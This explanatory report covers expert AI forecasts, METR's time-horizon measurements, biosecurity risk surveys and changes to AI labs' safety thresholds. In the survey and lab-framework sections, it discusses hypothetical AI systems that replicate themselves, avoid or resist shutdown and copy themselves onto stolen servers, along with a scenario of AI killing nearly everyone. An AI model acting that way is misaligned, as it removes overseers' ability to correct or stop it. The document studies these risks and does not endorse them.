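Depending on how the 2023 survey worded the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Although 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of respondents thought that six scenarios, including the spread of false information and authoritarian control of populations, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Those answers measure how much a harm worried respondents, not when they expected AI to be able to cause it.

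### Panels that forecast test scores

Later surveys took more of their questions from existing tests, which made the answers easier to check. The website AI Digest collected forecasts of 2025 results on benchmarks, including some that test AI research and hacking. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's 339 experts are deeply divided and expect far less from AI than the leaders of AI companies do. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and members of the public.

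AI systems have already outperformed several of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute treats as a hint of how much AI could contribute to AI research. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached the 2030 figure of 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven points.

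In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures task length by how long skilled people take. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

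Longer-range forecasts in the same survey moved less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares the panel's views of AI's impact by 2040 with its views nine months earlier. Panelists rated the impact on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

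The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The definition requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is easier than HLMI, which covers every task, yet the date is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI. The two surveys had different respondents and methods, so the gap is better evidence of how uncertain such dates are than of a change of opinion.

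Some forecasters have built a single test into their predictions more directly. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of one forecasting model used METR's time horizon to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A flaw in such a test would affect the predicted date.

### A dispute about three futures

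One LEAP question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-quality novels and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The experts' predictions averaged 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario.

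Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The size of the error depends on how much panelists would disagree in 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and 10% would choose it if not. An expected share of 23% then implies a probability of about 16%, because 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10% is roughly 23%. If the shares were 70% and 5%, the implied probability would be about 28%. The institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

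Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, with no option for less. One of the researchers replied that respondents who expected less could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. The reply reasonably addresses the missing option, but calling a scenario "slow" may still influence what people consider normal.

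The scenarios matter more for risk when forecasters use them as conditions for their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
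| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts clearly connected capabilities with danger. Their risk estimates were five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress over the longer periods, and about twelve times higher by 2030. But each scenario combines many abilities, from housework to scientific research, so their answers don't show which ones worried them. The difference was much smaller in the panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

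### Which findings would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find individual results that would change people's estimates. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%.

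Participants estimated how likely each possible event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated the estimate for the case where it did not happen, using the rule that a consistent forecaster's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is. In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If this happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she has to lower her estimate to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%.

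The table gives group medians for some of the events. Apart from the first, the names are the study's own short labels.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: worried / skeptics | Worried group's risk: if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI writes AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
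| AI coding | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solving novel math problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Cyberattacks | 20% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The skeptics would have raised their estimate tenfold if evaluators such as METR found that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations. This willingness supports the laboratories' decision to test for such abilities. Even so, the researchers expected that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, largely because the skeptics thought such a finding had a 1% chance of occurring.

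Ordinary progress would have changed the skeptics' estimate very little. They thought the coding event was more likely than not and planned to leave their estimate unchanged if it happened. Cyberattacks hardly mattered to either group's estimate, which makes sense because the question was about extinction, not harms such as criminals locking a hospital's computers.

These conditional estimates were also unstable. Participants twice considered a pair of AI-caused disasters with a rising death toll, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour with more careful wording. The worried group's median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. The second figure is lower than their estimate for a world without the disasters. Perhaps they thought such a warning would make governments act, but the gap between the two versions shows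 that a single conditional answer deserves little weight.

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller study of the same kind, run with the institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and how results on tests of AI research would change that estimate. The experts said 20% and the superforecasters 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their estimates would be 20.5% and 18%, which removes most of the disagreement. Neither group's estimate would have changed much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, since many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

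The groups still disagreed about what faster progress would lead to. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every extreme social outcome in the study, while the experts' was above 18%, and assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. People can therefore use a test of AI research to settle an argument about the speed of progress and still disagree as much about the danger.

### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

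The most direct evidence that a test result can change perceived risk comes from biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI passed various tests. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

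AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a test of 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists. It measures whether someone can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. People usually pick up this practical knowledge by working in a laboratory, so the test is a better proxy for an AI's ability to help with a weapon than MMLU's chemistry questions were.

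Most survey participants expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that this result prompted the researchers to check whether AI had already done so, and they found that OpenAI's o3 had as of April 2025.

The weighted-average rule helps explain why the expected date matters. If someone's overall estimate is 0.3% and passing the test would raise it to 1.5%, they can't think a pass is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians need not follow the rule exactly, but a fivefold increase still implies that people considered the result unlikely. Part of the increase therefore reflects how much the experts had underestimated AI.

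If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%, slightly less than for the virology test, even though making the virus is much closer to the harm than answering questions about experiments. The difference may be noise, because there were only 46 experts, or a high test score may have suggested a more capable AI in general. The experts were fairly hopeful about safeguards, and their estimate for the influenza scenario fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

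*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase, using a model based on past cases and expert estimates. The model assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the average epidemic's severity as well as on what AI can do.

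### When the results came in

After the o3 result, Perrigo (2025) wrote in TIME's *In the Loop* that, according to top experts, human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year before. But before the experts knew that AI had passed the test, they had said what they would think if it did. On learning the result, they might have raised their estimate to 1.5%, or decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed.

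A later survey suggests that forecasters did not settle at 1.5%. Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about much the same kind of outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%. The participants were different, some may not have heard about o3, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, we would expect a higher median if the earlier conditional estimate had been a good guide to what informed people would come to believe.

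Parry and colleagues also recorded an actual change of mind. The nonprofit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or roughly five people in the first group and four in the second.

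Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a modest change was probably sensible, even though the result was surprising. With so few successes in either group, the trial could not rule out that models helped a little. It also involved novices, and a model that can troubleshoot experiments may be more useful to someone with training. The forecasters expected the risk to rise again if later models did better, with a median estimate of 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

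These estimates are all very small probabilities, which people find hard to express. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they instead answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Changing the format therefore changed the median by a factor of 750,000, while the virology test result changed it by a factor of five. The fivefold increase is still informative because the experts gave both figures in the same format, but the initial 0.3% estimate is much less certain than it looks.

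## In 2024 and 2025, autonomy and AI research became measurable

In the autonomy tests of 2023, models completed only the easiest tasks, and there was little data on how well they could do AI research. Over the next two years, OpenAI and METR built three benchmarks of research work. METR also measured models from GPT-2 to o3 on one scale, the length of task they could complete. Its graph of the results became some of the best-known evidence in arguments about AI risk. But nearly all the tasks behind it involve software, and by early 2026 few of them were still hard for the best models.

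### Three tests of AI research

OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. An AI agent receives the data and the instructions, writes and runs code to train a model, and submits its predictions. Kaggle had already ranked the human competitors, so OpenAI could easily compare agents with people. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight.

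METR's RE-Bench, published a month later, is closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory. Its seven tasks include making a training script run faster without changing what it does, repairing a model whose internal word representations have been scrambled, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. Each task has a number to improve, such as running time or prediction error.

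To compare agents with people on RE-Bench, METR had 61 experts work on the same tasks, usually for eight hours. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agents at 32 hours, spread over several attempts. The agents made faster progress at first but gained less from extra time, so the comparison depended on the time limit.

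PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, measures how well agents can replicate 20 recent machine learning papers without seeing the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the replications into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model graded the attempts. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were studying for PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

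Models improved quickly on RE-Bench. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counted a run as a success if the model did as well as the average person did in about eight hours. By that standard, o1 succeeded in 7% of runs and o3, released about four months later, in 40%. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of runs on each of four RE-Bench tasks, where its predecessor had succeeded in between 0% and 50%.

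In all three benchmarks, however, someone else has already chosen the problem and defined success. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and a model could do very well on these tests without being good at that.

### How the time horizon works

A benchmark score means little outside its own benchmark, so Kwa and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

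The researchers assembled 170 tasks. HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning, security and reasoning problems, supplied 97 that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven, and the researchers wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

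The researchers then timed over 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in total, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The researchers set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves, and they rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours.

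Each model then tried each task about eight times. To turn its successes and failures into a horizon, the researchers fitted this curve:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(-β(ln *h* - ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers chose the *h* and β that best fit each model's results, giving less weight to tasks with many near-duplicates. The curve is the same one as in the earlier example of the easy, middling and hard tests, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so a model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*.

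For o1, *h* was 39 minutes. The table shows the predictions if β is 0.86, an illustrative value that makes the 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon, about the usual ratio.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance that o1 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80% |
| 39 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 28% |
| 8 hours | 10% |

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours) in about mid-2029. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 moves that date forward by about two and a half years.

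The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, but people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take them much less than two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

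A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can keep trying, but a model that must stay undetected on stolen servers can make few mistakes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success rates might decline exponentially with task length, as they would if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. A model's 99% horizon would then be about one-seventieth of its 50% horizon, or 34 seconds for o1. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take far more tasks.

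### What the measure would have recorded from 2019

The longer tasks could not distinguish between models from before 2023. GPT-3 failed all of them, and GPT-3.5 succeeded on about 1% of its HCAST runs. This is why Kwa and colleagues wrote the very short tasks, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. They wrote them before seeing any model's answers, to avoid favoring a particular result. GPT-2 got 40% of these tasks right, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. (For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the researchers used close substitutes because OpenAI no longer offered the originals.)

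The horizons below come from different versions of METR's tasks and analysis, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (updated version) | November 2023 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
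| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Someone making these measurements in March 2022 would have found that the horizon had grown 18-fold in 37 months, doubling about every nine months. Extrapolating from the 36-second horizon at that time, they would have expected models to reach eight-hour tasks around 2029. Models reached them in early 2026. The measure would therefore have given a useful warning years before any agent could do a day's work, but the predicted date would have been about three years too late.

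Even that somewhat overrates the measure. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and there were few tasks between 30 seconds and four minutes long, the range the horizon must have been in at some point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models can also guess some of the multiple-choice answers, which affects the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Above all, nobody in 2019 had much reason to see picking the right file as an early stage of autonomous work. Kwa and colleagues trace related ideas to 2020, but the proposal to rate AI by the length of task on which it beats human experts dates from 2023.

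The backward extension still matters for deciding whether dangerous abilities were too weak to measure. A realistic test of autonomy would have shown nothing in 2020, but a test of the small steps that make up autonomous work, if one had existed, would have shown steady growth.

### From a graph to arguments about risk

Kwa and colleagues linked the time horizon to danger from the start. They wrote that a sufficiently capable AI could replicate itself or develop weapons autonomously, and they could not rule out that a model with a one-month horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm. The link is most direct for autonomous replication and automated AI R&D, since both involve long software tasks. A horizon is much weaker evidence of whether a model could help someone grow a virus, and no evidence of whether it would try to escape.

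The graph soon reached a much wider audience than the paper. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it constantly, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which is written for governments. After the Opus 4.6 result in February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the mood had gone "from feverish to panicked".

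The best-known use of the trend was in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone. The forecast assumed each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the one before. Transformer reports that the group later called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

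The *AI 2027* scenario could be checked because it used a measured trend. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. One commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, read the *AI 2027* curve as predicting about four hours by the end of 2025 and considered GPT-5 strong evidence against it. The commenter was right about 2025, since the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, although it rose to 3.1 hours in May. The curve was therefore at least five months ahead of actual progress, a modest error for a forecast of more than tenfold growth in nine months.

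Individual forecasters also revised their expectations with each new result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought very fast progress might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days that year.

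In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The next month, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

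### Clean tasks and messy work

Many critics object that the tasks are unlike real work. A program scores every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves cooperating or competing with others. Kwa and colleagues examined this by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

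METR's main reply is that models do worse on messier tasks but improve on them about as fast. Between early 2023 and May 2025, models' success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier half and the cleaner half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. The reply is convincing for the tasks METR tested, but even the messier ones are tidy compared with most jobs, so they can't show whether progress is as fast on really messy work.

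A model's time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR timed contractors who had never seen the project they were working on. On a few real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. A model with a one-hour horizon might therefore help a newcomer to a project but hinder someone who maintains it.

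That difference may help explain METR's other famous result of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The trial's result is compatible with the time horizon, though some people took it as a refutation. The horizon is based on models working alone on self-contained tasks that a program grades. The trial measured whether early-2025 tools saved time for experts in large, familiar projects, where the code also had to satisfy other people. It shows that a model with a long horizon doesn't necessarily make skilled people faster. It also shows that their own impressions of AI's usefulness are unreliable, which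 is a problem for any estimate of AI R&D progress that relies on asking researchers how much AI helps them.

The 19% slowdown is now an old result. METR had already pointed to newer data on how AI accelerates developers in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script, a task similar to one in RE-Bench. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot shows that the newer model helped more on this one task, but because no group worked without AI, it does not measure how much either model helped.

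### Few long tasks and wide error bars

METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but none was longer than 30 hours, and the best models could already do most of them. At that point small choices start to matter a lot. METR (2026) tested several of them on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in an analysis of its own methods:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
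| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that anyone can see online | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The model looks worse in the second row, despite its extra successes, because the fitted curve has only one slope. A few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Leaving out the public tasks matters mainly because they include RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

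The measurements of how long tasks take people are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. People often failed the longest tasks. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the contractors as they would for a model, they got only about 1.5 hours. They considered this too low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early.

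*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. Across 26 models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth in horizons around 2024.

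METR has always been more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, since an error that affects all models equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend itself, but this has not been tested.

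Forecasts also depend most on the doubling time. Using o1 as the starting point, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI with a one-month horizon would arrive 0.6 years later if true horizons were half as long as measured, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

### The estimates of late 2026

METR (2026) estimated in its January revision that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, compared with 165 days using the older tasks. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The task suite had been built to avoid saturation, but it reached this limit in a little over a year.

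In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days since o3, it would have reached only about 13 hours by then.

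The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that needs judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The ratings were improving, though, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish because nobody can check the answers automatically.

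Companies' own work provides another comparison. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, not a week. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

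Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger at an 80% success rate. Naam puts the best 80% horizon on METR-style tasks at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores, so it is not a METR measurement. The 80% level also exaggerates the gap if some of the real tasks are impossible or badly specified. If more than one task in five were impossible, no model could reach 80%.

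If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, even a 133-fold gap would be only about seven doublings, or just over two years at the November pace. Naam argues from OpenAI's figures for June to October that horizons on real work grow much more slowly. If that continues, dates extrapolated from METR's graph will be wrong by much more than two years, but five months of data from one company are too little to settle the question.

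## From 2024, autonomy and persuasion changed their place in lab thresholds

While METR was learning to measure autonomous work, the companies were changing what they would have to do if a model scored high. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped tying safeguards directly to self-replication and instead set thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google added a similar category to its own five months later.

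### From self-replication to AI research

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that passed half of a set of ARA tasks needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from October 15 of that year, turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic must then test the model further and work out later safeguards in more detail. It aims to have security at or near the ASL-3 level by then, but the checkpoint does not require it.

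Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed ARA at the level it first set did not call for ASL-3. It did not explain in its changelog what evidence changed its view.

METR's later measurements suggest that the old threshold was low. Anthropic's 2023 rule allowed ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, METR's curve for o1, released in December 2024, implies a 96% chance of passing a typical two-hour task and a 65% chance of passing an eight-hour one. The true chances would be lower, because a model tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same task. METR's tasks also differed from Anthropic's. Even so, models of that period were probably close to the old threshold, although GPT-4o had failed at full ARA tasks earlier that year.

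The same calculation also supports Anthropic's critics, since the company relaxed its rule at about the time models might have triggered it. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter asked why the company had replaced a concerning ability with a much riskier one as the trigger for safeguards. The commenter withdrew a claim that the old policy had fully specified its tests in advance, but maintained that passing half the tasks was a more objective trigger than an internal judgment. The old threshold was probably too low, but it was also the easiest for outsiders to check.

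The new threshold for AI R&D would be met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if AI progress sped up so much that one year brought two years' worth. Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year and that better training methods had added a factor of 2.8, and it guessed informally that improvements after training had added another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year in effective compute, so two years' worth is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic has revised the threshold several times since.

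Anthropic chose AI R&D because rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to notice and handle other risks. That is a good reason to track AI R&D, but it does not show that replication is harmless.

OpenAI made a similar change on April 15, 2025, when it split its "model autonomy" category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. ARA and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction) became research categories. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for research categories, but a model with such an ability does not automatically need new safeguards. OpenAI said the threat models for ARA and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough, while self-improvement posed a plausible and new risk that might be impossible to reverse.

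OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) makes a mature threat model harder to write because it covers only severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that breaks into servers to copy itself would therefore count mainly as a cybersecurity risk. The remaining scenario, in which a model funds itself, resists shutdown and does enormous damage through other crimes, is much less obvious.

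thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that autonomy was advancing quickly and that a new benchmark, RepliBench, already suggested models were close to replicating themselves. The broader complaint was that a company cannot rely on defending only against attacks it can describe in detail. This seems especially relevant to ARA, because the worry is partly about what a system would do once nobody could switch it off.

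### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first framework treated persuasion as one of four main risks. At the top level, "critical", a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reports that the company's recent models had reached "medium" by April 2025, the highest level its rules then allowed for release. The new version of the framework dropped the medium level and removed persuasion altogether, without making it a research category.

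OpenAI's two main reasons were that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as standards for showing where a picture or video came from. It said it would handle the rest by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

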